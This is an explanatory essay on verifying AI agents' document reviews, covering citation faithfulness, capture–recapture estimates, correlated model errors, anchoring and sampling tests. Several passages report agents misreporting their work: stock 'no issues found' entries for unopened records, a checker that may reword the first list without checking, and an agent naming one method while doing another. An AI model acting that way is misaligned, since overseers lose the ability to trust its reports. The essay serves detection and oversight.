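A citation can pass that comparison and still misrepresent how the agent reached its conclusion. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. If a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it may answer from memory and then look for a document that supports the answer. The researchers call this post-rationalisation, and the resulting citation looks the same as a faithful one.

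Wallat and colleagues ran Command R+, a model built to answer from supplied documents, on real search questions with five documents each. They then copied a few words from the model's answer into another document and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it came from outside the original set, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The copied words did not make the document meaningfully more relevant to the question, so the researchers took the new citations as signs that the model was matching words.

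The test covered one model, now long out of date, and had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

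When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases. In the control, without the planted words, it did so in 100% of cases, because they had selected passages it already cited. The 79% to 90% rate therefore doesn't show that the planted words led the model to cite the passage. The earlier figure of 55% may have the same flaw. When they looked only at the sentence whose words they had copied, they found a real effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, although three of the four datasets had few such cases.

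For relevant but uncited passages, the control is necessarily zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The rates here are still far below 57%, presumably because the model, prompt and scoring were different. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other teams had trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

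| Questions from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the three agents improved by a detectable amount. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The result is unsurprising, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the passage it used. The agents had been trained to search for themselves but received five fixed passages here, so they may behave differently in normal use.

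Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge an innocent explanation. After the change, the altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites that passage. They have not checked by hand how often this applies.

Every passage in both experiments was already in the context window, which is the most important fact for someone checking coverage. A post-rationalised citation can therefore be good evidence that the record reached the agent, but it is poor evidence that the agent based its conclusion on the record. In a file review, the agent might judge a contract sound from its title, write the verdict, and then open the file to find a quotation. The final report would not show this, but a log with timestamps would if the agent had saved a draft before it first opened the file.

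A company can test a few important findings in a similar way, by removing the cited clause from a copy of the contract and running the review again. If the agent still reports the clause, the finding did not depend on that passage. If the finding disappears, it may have depended on the passage, but agents' results vary enough between runs that one repetition is weak evidence.

### "Nothing found", two hundred times

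Most entries in a review concern records with no fault. The easiest entry to write is a stock phrase such as "reviewed, no issues found", which an agent can use for all 60 records it didn't open as well as for the 122 it opened and saw nothing wrong in. Agents seem willing to fill in such forms, judging by the audit-trail task in BS-Bench.

An agent that has read a clean contract carefully may still write a stock phrase such as "nothing found", so the phrase isn't a sign of dishonesty. In the invented review, a record marked this way has a 67% chance of having been opened, the same as a record with no citation. If the company counts entries, it will find 200 and conclude that the review is complete, so a rule that accepts stock phrases can leave the company worse informed than a report with visible blanks would.

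Requiring a quotation unique to each record closes this gap, within the limits already described. Where a quotation isn't practical, as with photographs or scans of handwriting, the agent can describe something specific, such as "warehouse lease, rent reviewed every March, no break clause". A reader can test ten of these descriptions by shuffling them and asking a fresh model to match each to its record. If all ten said "no issues found", the model would get one right on average, the same as matching at random.

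## Whether the second pass misses the same records

A company that can't rely on one report's entries may pay for a blind second pass and compare the two lists of findings. The benefit depends on whether the second agent skips the same records as the first. The company sees only the two lists, so it has to work out from them how much both agents missed.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

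Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the herd. Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that in 1975 the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for proofreading.

Suppose there are *N* faults. The first pass finds each one with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, and neither pass affects the other. The first then reports about *n*₁ = *pN* faults, the second about *n*₂ = *qN*, and about *m* = *pqN* appear on both lists. The unknown probabilities cancel out:

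$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

This is the capture–recapture estimate. It assumes that the passes are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find.

The invented review contains 30 faults. In each pass, an agent opens 140 records and reports 18 of the 21 faults in them. The estimate depends on which 140 records the second agent opens.

| | Gaps fall independently | Both passes skip the same 60 | Second pass opens those 60 and 80 others |
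|---|---|---|---|
| Faults on both lists | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Estimated total | 29.5 | 21.6 | 36 |
| Faults found by either pass | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Estimated still missing | 4.5 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Actually missing | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The estimate is almost exactly right when the two agents skip records independently. If both skip the same 60 records, the company would conclude that it had found essentially every fault, even though nine are in records that neither agent opened.

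To see why, let *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ be the chances that the first and second pass find fault *j*. The estimate is then roughly

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \operatorname{Cov}(p,q)\,/\,(\bar p\,\bar q)}$$

where the bars are averages over all faults. If faults that are hard for one pass are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. A fault in a record that both agents skip is an extreme case, because neither has any chance of finding it. In the middle column the formula gives 21 (21.6 after rounding the overlap), which is the number of faults in the 140 opened records. It counts what the two agents could have found.

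The lists alone can't reveal this problem, because two careful agents that opened every record in a set with only 21 or 22 faults would also be expected to produce two lists of 18 with 15 in common. A company that has the log can tell the two situations apart. It can apply the formula only to the records both agents opened, to estimate the faults they overlooked, and count the unopened records directly.

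With so few faults, chance also affects the estimate. Even if the passes are independent and each finds 18 of the 30, the overlap is between 9 and 13 about 94% of the time, so the estimate can easily be anywhere from 25 to 36.

### How well the estimate worked for software inspections

Software engineers began using capture–recapture during testing in the 1970s to estimate how many defects a system contained. In the early 1990s they applied it to inspections, where the estimate can help them decide whether to inspect a document again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) is the most thorough test. It used inspections by professionals at a NASA centre, who had searched eight versions of requirements documents for 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had read each version separately, so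 the researchers could form every possible pair, trio and larger team and compare each team's estimate with the true count.

With two inspectors, three of the standard estimators gave results that were far too low, with median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. The −45% error was for the statistical model behind the simple formula, and an error of that size would mean estimating about 17 defects when there were 30. Another estimator came closer on average but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. Briand and colleagues considered a median error beyond 20% in either direction too large to be practical, and found no estimator satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors.

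They also tried to correct the estimates by scaling them up according to the usual error on other documents. For pairs, this brought the median closer to the truth but multiplied the variance by two to four. Estimates that had been nearly right became much too high.

The estimates are probably low because some defects are easier to find than others. Both inspectors find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would if the inspectors' findings were independent. The estimators that worked best with four or five inspectors allowed for this.

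Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on naturally occurring defects in requirements documents from a student project. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

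A low estimate is therefore more likely than a high one when two readers work from the same material. None of this research concerned agents that leave files unopened. If both passes skip the same files, they will miss any faults in them, in addition to the faults that are hard to find. For two blind passes by agents, it seems safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. If the lists contain 25 faults, an estimate of 40 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of 26 does little to justify stopping.

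### Do different models miss the same faults?

A second pass by the same model may miss the same records, because both runs share training and tendencies. Using a different model for the second pass helps only if the two models miss different records.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that switching to a different model may add less variety as models improve.

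Part of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that nearly every model chooses certain wrong options, so a pair's agreement has to be compared with how often models in general choose each option. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. On a small set of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

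A second pass is more useful than these figures suggest, because the results don't have to be decided by a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, and on a legal exam nobody can tell which model to believe. In a file review, a company can check every finding from either pass against its record, so only one pass has to be right about each record.

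*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how often AI systems overlook the same faults, which is also different from choosing the same wrong answer. It planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems caught. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both caught exactly the same errors. On errors in citations and numbers, two of the best systems had a correlation of about 0.04, which is close to the independence that the formula assumes.

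### A second reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the remedy more directly, using 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, according to the run logs. Song compared reviews by the same model in a fresh session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 if their detections had been independent, and together they found 85. The capture–recapture formula estimates the total as 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, so a user would have expected about 17 more, when 65 actually remained. The reviewers came from different companies, and both received each piece in full, so skipped files did not cause this large underestimate.

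Adding a second model still helped. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found only 64. But GPT-5.4 found 64 on its own, so the advantage may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82 of the same 145, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A different model is therefore worth trying as a second reader if it is also a good reviewer.

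A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to their training. Most of these were false reports that a feature or tool did not exist, probably because the reviewer's training data did not include it.

Weaknesses in the comparison could affect the overlap. All the material was in Korean, but most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on shared Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

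A person may be less likely than another model to miss the same records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions on 316 studies that belonged in a review. Seven of the studies appeared in only one set each, and that set always came from a human workflow. The count leaves out any relevant studies that every workflow rejected, because the researchers could confirm only studies that at least one workflow had put forward. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar pattern when models and experts identified the limitations of published studies. Models tended to name the same limitations as each other, while experts named different, complementary ones.

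### Do agents skip the same files?

In the planted-error experiments, the difficulty was noticing errors, whereas an agent reviewing 200 records also decides which ones to open. Two agents may make similar choices. If both work down the same directory listing in the same order and stop early, they miss the same records at the end. If both print the files with one command and the harness cuts the middle of the output, they miss the same records in the middle. If both search for "password" and "secret", they miss a fault in a record that contains neither word.

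A second pass can miss exactly the same records as the first. When the shop in the experiment by Li and colleagues promoted its own favourites, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on page one every time, so further passes would have added no coverage. File reviews probably vary more from pass to pass, because agents mix searching and reading.

OverclaimBench has the data to measure this, because Smyth and colleagues repeated their runs and recorded which files each run touched. For each pair of incomplete runs by the same model on the same scenario, one could compare the number of files both left untouched with the number expected if the gaps were independent. In the invented review, two independent gaps of 60 records would share 18. For every nine records beyond those 18 that both agents skip, the review misses about one more fault.

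A company can make the two passes miss different records by changing the reading order. Suppose each agent opens the first 140 records on its list and stops. If the second agent gets the list in reverse, the two together open all 200 records, as in the last column of the earlier table. If it gets a shuffled list, they open about 182. Reversing the list works better than shuffling it for agents that stop early, but does nothing for agents that choose files by name or by searching. These numbers are calculated, not measured, and they assume the agent follows the order it receives. A script that supplies the records in that order would ensure this.

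Assigning the second agent the records that the first did not cite is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the agents having different habits. The evidence for this is indirect but strong, since it comes from the defect rates in OverclaimBench. The two lists can then no longer support an estimate, but a company that wants to find faults gains more than it loses. If the second agent reads only the 60 uncited records, the lists don't overlap, and the formula would require dividing by zero. If it also reads 80 others, the estimate comes out too high.

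### What happens when the checker sees the first report

Two passes can also agree because the second agent has read the first one's conclusions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly an earlier verdict affects a later one. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4.

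Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by about 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 14. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers.

A second experiment is closer to checking a review. It used 441 messages that people had sorted into three classes by whether the messages complied with a set of rules. A small model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly when it did not see the small model's label, but only 11.3% when it did. The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the other 219 messages. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%).

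Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict worked in one test but not in another. In the message experiment, this instruction kept accuracy at 74.4% with or without the false label. In a scoring test on a single text, it did not reduce the earlier verdict's effect, and asking the model to reason step by step increased that effect by almost half. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the earlier verdict.

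For a file review, this suggests that a checker who sees "record 147: no fault found" is less likely to find the fault in record 147. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the models are from 2025 or earlier and judged short texts, not long records. But withholding the verdict takes no extra work. Whoever assigns the uncited records can send only their identifiers, and a claim-to-record check can use just the claim and the cited passage, as Sauron's does.

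Withholding the first report from the second agent's prompt isn't enough if the agent can open the file, so the report should also be deleted from the agent's workspace. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt at a blind review in which the prompt left out all earlier figures and verdicts but listed files for the reviewer to use, two of which contained the figures. The two reviews agreed, but this proved nothing, because the second reviewer had access to the first one's results. The second reviewer still raised six substantive points that six earlier rounds had missed, including a count that should have been 67 instead of 71. This was a single uncontrolled case, so it is only a hint that fresh instructions help.

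If a model merges two blind reviews, the order in which it reads them can still affect the result. In *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o gave the first peer review it read a weight of 0.255 in its overall verdict, compared with 0.193 for human committees. Using a program to match the findings avoids this problem.

### Asking the same agent to look again

An agent that rechecks its work in the same session can still see its first report and everything that led to it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers without outside information. Those models are obsolete, but Song found a similar pattern in 2026. A repeated review in the same session caught 22.7% of the planted errors, compared with 28.3% for a single review, and raised more false alarms per correct finding.

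Starting a fresh session helped less than Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review*, had suggested. After Song removed one doubtful run, the fresh session's F1 was 1.5 points higher than that of a single review in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the repeated review was significantly worse than the review in a fresh session.

These results concern text the model had already been given. An agent that goes back and opens 60 unread files receives outside information, so the results give no reason to expect such a recheck to fail. The difficulty is getting the agent to open the files, and a list of missing identifiers would prompt it to do so better than a request to check again.

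### When the checker did not check

The second agent's claim to have checked all 200 records is no more reliable than the first agent's. Suppose it opens no records and returns the first list in different words. Both lists then contain the same 18 faults, and the formula gives 18 × 18 / 18 = 18. This is the most reassuring estimate possible, since it implies that no faults were missed, but the company gets it without any second check having taken place.

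An agent can also name one check and carry out another. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to use capture–recapture to estimate how many unique documents a group of overlapping sources contained. The agent named this method but scaled up a small sample instead, although it had already downloaded the document fingerprints needed to measure the overlap. A critic model that read the record of the agent's actions detected the difference. The agent's second estimate was better, but the extra measurement used up budget and lowered its efficiency score. A reward that includes efficiency would therefore give agents some reason to skip the real check.

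Missing work can be counted as completed even when the agent makes no false claim. In Song's experiment, 14 review sessions crashed or returned unreadable output, and they were originally scored as reviews that found no errors. In the doubtful run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word inside the script that had saved them, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them during a review. An audit of the session records exposed both problems. A company that runs a second pass should likewise check the log to confirm that the pass finished and to see which records it opened.

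Without a log, the company can still test for missed records by planting faults, and this test doesn't depend on how the two agents' gaps overlap. Harlan Mills proposed the method for software in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. Suppose the company plants ten faults in randomly chosen records before the first review. An agent that opens 140 records and spots six of every seven faults in them will report about six of the planted faults along with its 18 real ones. The estimated number of real faults is then 18 × 10 / 6 = 30. This is correct even though the agent never opened 60 records, because the planted faults are spread over those records too. Planting new faults before the second pass would also expose a list copied from the first, which could not contain them.

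Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. The agent would report between four and eight of them about nine times in ten, which puts the estimate between 23 and 45. Critics of Mills's method also argued that artificial faults are easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate too low. This matters less for records the agent doesn't open, because it misses both obvious and subtle faults in them.

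## What the checks cost and when they are worth it

Every check costs money that the company could instead spend on making sure the agent opens every record in the first review. Suppose each record is 500 tokens long, which is realistic because the files that Smyth and colleagues used average from about 170 tokens in the security audit to about 1,600 in the proof review. Suppose also that the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

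| Check on the invented review | Tokens | Price | Missed faults found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the manifest with the log | None | None | 0, but identifies the 60 unopened records |
| Write an entry for every record | 8,000 output (40 each) | $0.20 | 0, but identifies the 60 |
| Compare the 18 findings with their records | 9,000 input | $0.05 | 0 |
| Reread 30 of the 182 uncited records | 15,000 input | $0.08 | About 2 |
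| Read the 60 records the log shows as unopened | 30,000 input | $0.15 | About 8 |
| Read all 182 uncited records | 91,000 input | $0.46 | About 10 |
| Second pass over all 200 | 100,000 input | $0.50 | About 10 |

The table counts each record once and excludes instructions and the second reader's output. As before, it assumes that the second reader spots six of every seven faults.

Writing the 200 entries costs more than reading the 60 unopened records, because output tokens are more expensive than input tokens. A company that has the log therefore has little reason to require an entry for every record just to measure coverage. Without the log, 20 cents is a low price for finding out which records have no evidence.

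The unopened records are also the best place to look for missed faults. Reading them takes about 3,900 tokens per fault found. Reading the other 122 uncited records, which the first agent opened, takes about 23,700 tokens per fault, because they contain only three. If the first agent had opened all 200 records, it would have read the same extra 30,000 tokens and found about the same eight faults. On this simple count, prevention and a gap review based on the log use the same number of tokens, and both find more faults per token than a full second pass.

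### Why real bills are higher

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent opens the 200 records one at a time, the model processes 500 tokens after the first, 1,000 after the second and 100,000 after the last. The total is

$$500 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 10{,}050{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

about 100 times the length of the records.

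Many providers reduce this cost by caching. They store the processed form of earlier text and charge less when the harness sends it again. The last column below assumes that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price and that storage is free.

| How one session reads the 200 records | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one call | 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
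| Ten per call | 1,050,000 | $5.25 | $0.98 |
| One per call | 10,050,000 | $50.25 | $5.48 |

How an agent fetches the records can therefore affect the cost far more than the choice of check. A script that starts a new session for each record, with 500 tokens of instructions each time, sends only 200,000 tokens and costs $1.00 even without caching.

Checking can also use fewer input tokens than prevention. If the first agent continues from record 140 to record 200, one record per call, those last 60 records add 5.1 million input tokens, because each call also resends the first 140. A fresh agent that reads only the 60 processes 0.9 million, though it loses this advantage if it has to reopen many of the old records to compare them with the new ones.

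Models also write reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill it as output. At 200 tokens of reasoning per record, a full pass would cost another $1.00, double the price of reading the records once. But raising the agent's budget doesn't guarantee that it reads more. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which agents stopped early or left available tool calls unused.

### Measured costs of verification

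Sanayei and colleagues published the costs of Sauron, their grader that checks every claim against its source. With GPT-5.6 Sol, grading 100 personal-assistant runs cost $298, or about 12 cents per criterion. Gandalf, the strongest rival, cost $388. Sauron was only 23% cheaper than Gandalf despite reading fewer than half as many input tokens, so input tokens alone don't predict cost well.

Their experiments with parts of Sauron switched off also show what each part costs.

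| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No checking of claims against sources | −0.03 | 60% |
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 100% |
| Whole log placed in the context window | +0.01 | 303% |
| A separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 163% |

Checking claims raised the cost by two-thirds. Access to the log added no cost, because Sauron retrieved only the parts it needed. Separate sessions cost more because they had to fetch the same evidence repeatedly. This extra cost should be smaller for 200 unrelated contracts than for 26 criteria about one run.

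Proving that something is absent costs more. On the collection of real agent errors, the grader had to decide whether each of 21 kinds of error occurred anywhere in a run, which could mean examining the whole run. Sauron cost $841, about twice as much as its rivals. Ruling out a fault in a clean record is expensive for the same reason. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron cost $202 and still scored higher than both rivals with GPT-5.6 Sol. So a checker may not need the most expensive model, although grading agents' runs is a different task from finding faults in contracts.

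Checking quotations takes even less computation. *Document review & citations, end to end* describes a staged design in which only citations that fail text matching go to the judge models, with one call per judge. In the worst case, 200 record-level entries and three judges would mean 600 calls. The software checks the budget first and caps the number of calls per message.

A budget limit also requires a rule for items the checker doesn't reach. Sauron marks undecided criteria as failed when its budget runs out, which can cause false alarms. Marking them as passed would hide the unfinished work, so a separate label such as "not checked" seems better for a file review.

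### False alarms, disputes and delay

Investigating reported faults can easily cost more than running the model. If a person earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to investigate each report, each one costs $10. In the planted-fault experiment, Sauron cost $0.21 per run and raised a false alarm on 2% of clean runs. Another grader, Agent-as-a-Judge, cost $0.07 per run but raised a false alarm on 42%. Including investigations, checking a clean run would cost about $0.41 with Sauron and $4.27 with Agent-as-a-Judge.

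The same arithmetic applies to the invented review. If the second reader wrongly reports a fault in 5% of clean records, reading the 60 unopened records produces about eight real findings and two or three false ones. Investigating them all costs about $103, or $13 per real fault, so the 15 cents spent on reading the records hardly matters. The 122 opened but uncited records produce two or three real findings and about six false ones, at $33 per real fault. Reading the unopened records is still better value, but the difference is much smaller than the token counts suggested.

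Some reports lead to disputes that more evidence can't settle. Of Sauron's 65 disagreements with human graders, 48 arose because Sauron applied a criterion more strictly than they did, often failing a run over the criterion's literal wording or a single subclause. At the same rate, a review with 200 entries would produce about five disputes. A company can avoid some of these by defining more precisely what counts as a fault before the review starts.

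Checks also take time. Sauron took 17 minutes to grade ten runs one after another, while Gandalf took 71. A blind second pass can run alongside the first review and may add no delay. A gap review has to wait for the first agent to finish, though several agents can then split the unopened records.

Requiring quotations can keep useful synthesis out of the report, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. An agent might notice across 80 contracts that payment terms have grown longer over the past three years, though no single sentence says so. If every statement needs a quotation, the agent may leave the pattern out, and the reader can't tell that it's missing. Accepting a list of records instead of a quotation, as for counts, reduces this risk.

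### Rereading a random sample

Instead of reading all 182 uncited records, the company could draw 30 at random. As with the earlier sample of ten, the chance of drawing at least one faulty record is one minus the chance that all of them are clean. The first is clean with probability 170/182, the next with probability 169/181, and so on, which gives

$$1 - \binom{170}{30}\Big/\binom{182}{30} \approx 0.89.$$

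The reader also has to notice the fault. If the reader spots six in seven faults, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 85%.

Finding a faulty record proves that the first report was incomplete, but gives only a rough idea of how many others remain. A typical sample would contain two faulty records, which suggests 12 in the full 182, but finding two would also be unsurprising if the full set contained more than 30.

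A clean sample is weaker evidence than people may expect. The last column below gives the largest number of faulty records that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a clean sample, assuming the reader catches every fault in the sample.

| Records sampled, of 182 | Chance of including one of the 12 faults | Faulty records that could remain after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 45 |
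| 30 | 89% | 15 |
| 60 | 99% | 7 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 3 |

If the 30 sampled records are clean, the company can be fairly confident that no more than 15 of the 182 contain a fault. But the invented review has 12 faulty records, which a clean sample wouldn't rule out. A clean sample also doesn't show that the agent opened the other 152 records, since unopened records can be clean too.

Sampling saves less than it appears to if the company rereads everything after finding a fault. The company has an 85% chance of needing to read the remaining 152 records, so it will read about 79,000 tokens on average, compared with 91,000 if it skips the sample. Sampling saves more when faults are rare or the set of records is much larger.

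### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar sample when they search company files for evidence. They call the documents that the search or review left out the *null set*, and the share of those that are relevant the *elusion*. To estimate the elusion, someone reads a random sample from the null set and counts the relevant ones.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered this test in *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al.* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The case was likely to involve millions of documents, and both sides had agreed to find the relevant ones by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword to be checked after the keyword search, but the defendants objected to the cost.

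The court accepted the plaintiffs' proposed 95% confidence level and margin of error of two percentage points. The defendants had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample and then discuss with the plaintiffs whether the search terms needed changing. The court did not demand a perfect search, but it judged the sample proportionate because the stakes were high, the defendants held most of the information, and they had offered no evidence that the sampling would seriously burden them.

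For a very large set, those settings require about

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}401$$

documents. For a smaller set of *N* documents, the required number is

$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0-1)/N}.$$

With the 182 uncited records, the sample would be 170, so the company might as well read them all. With a million records, the sample would be only about 2,400. At 500 tokens per record, a model could read that sample once for $6, compared with $2,500 for the full million. A person spending one minute on each sampled record would need 40 hours.

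Even if a sample of 2,401 documents contains no relevant ones, a null set of one million could still contain about 1,250. That may be good enough for a lawsuit, but it would do little to reassure a company looking for one disastrous contract.

ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, notes that elusion tests have grown popular partly because other measurements need very large samples when relevant documents are rare. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the result can mislead if the sample includes only documents that nobody read, because the test then misses relevant documents that someone read and wrongly rejected.

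In the article's hypothetical search, reviewers found an estimated 76% of the relevant documents based on the test, but 37% based on samples from all the groups. The gap is so large because the example assumes that 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. The article also cites a more persuasive real case, from a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. Based on an elusion sample, the search appeared to have found every relevant document, but the estimate was 64% based on a blind expert review of a sample from the full collection. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, but his objection follows from how the sample is drawn.

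Some courts require a broader sample. Magistrate Judge Gilbert's 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.* is the best-known model. According to ACEDS, the order's test mixes 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed. An expert then judges them all without knowing which group each came from.

In the invented review, the problem would arise if the company used the log to sample only the 60 unopened records. On average, it would correctly estimate that those records contain nine faults, and it would conclude that the report contained 18 of 27 faults, or 67%. The true figure is 18 of 30, or 60%, because the report also missed three faults in records the agent opened. Sampling the 182 uncited records avoids this error. A company with the log can do better by sampling the opened and unopened records separately, then mixing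 them so that the reader doesn't know which ones the agent opened.

### Choosing a check

Which check is most worthwhile depends mainly on how serious a missed fault would be, how many records there are, and whether the company can see the log.

| Situation | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred records, low stakes | Read the unopened records | Require citations for findings and reread about 30 uncited records |
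| A few hundred records, high stakes | Make sure the agent opens everything, then run a second pass over all of it | Require a quotation from every record, then run a second pass over all of it |
| Hundreds of thousands of records | Have a script read the unopened records if the budget allows, and sample the rest | Sample cited and uncited records separately |

With the log, opening every record first is usually better value than inferring coverage from the report. A second pass then only has to find faults the first reader overlooked. At the assumed false-alarm rate and wage, it is worth doing if finding a fault saves the company more than about $33. Most contract errors probably exceed that, but a misspelling in a support ticket doesn't.

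At larger scales, investigating the reports becomes the main expense. Reading a million records once costs $2,500 at the assumed price, but a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false reports, which would cost about $500,000 to investigate. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than finding a cheaper model.

Without the log, the company has to pay for indirect evidence such as quotations, samples or another reading. If it hires a supplier to do the review, asking for the log in the contract may be cheaper than any of these. The supplier holds most of the information, as the defendants did in the Rockford case, and can save the log during the review at little cost.
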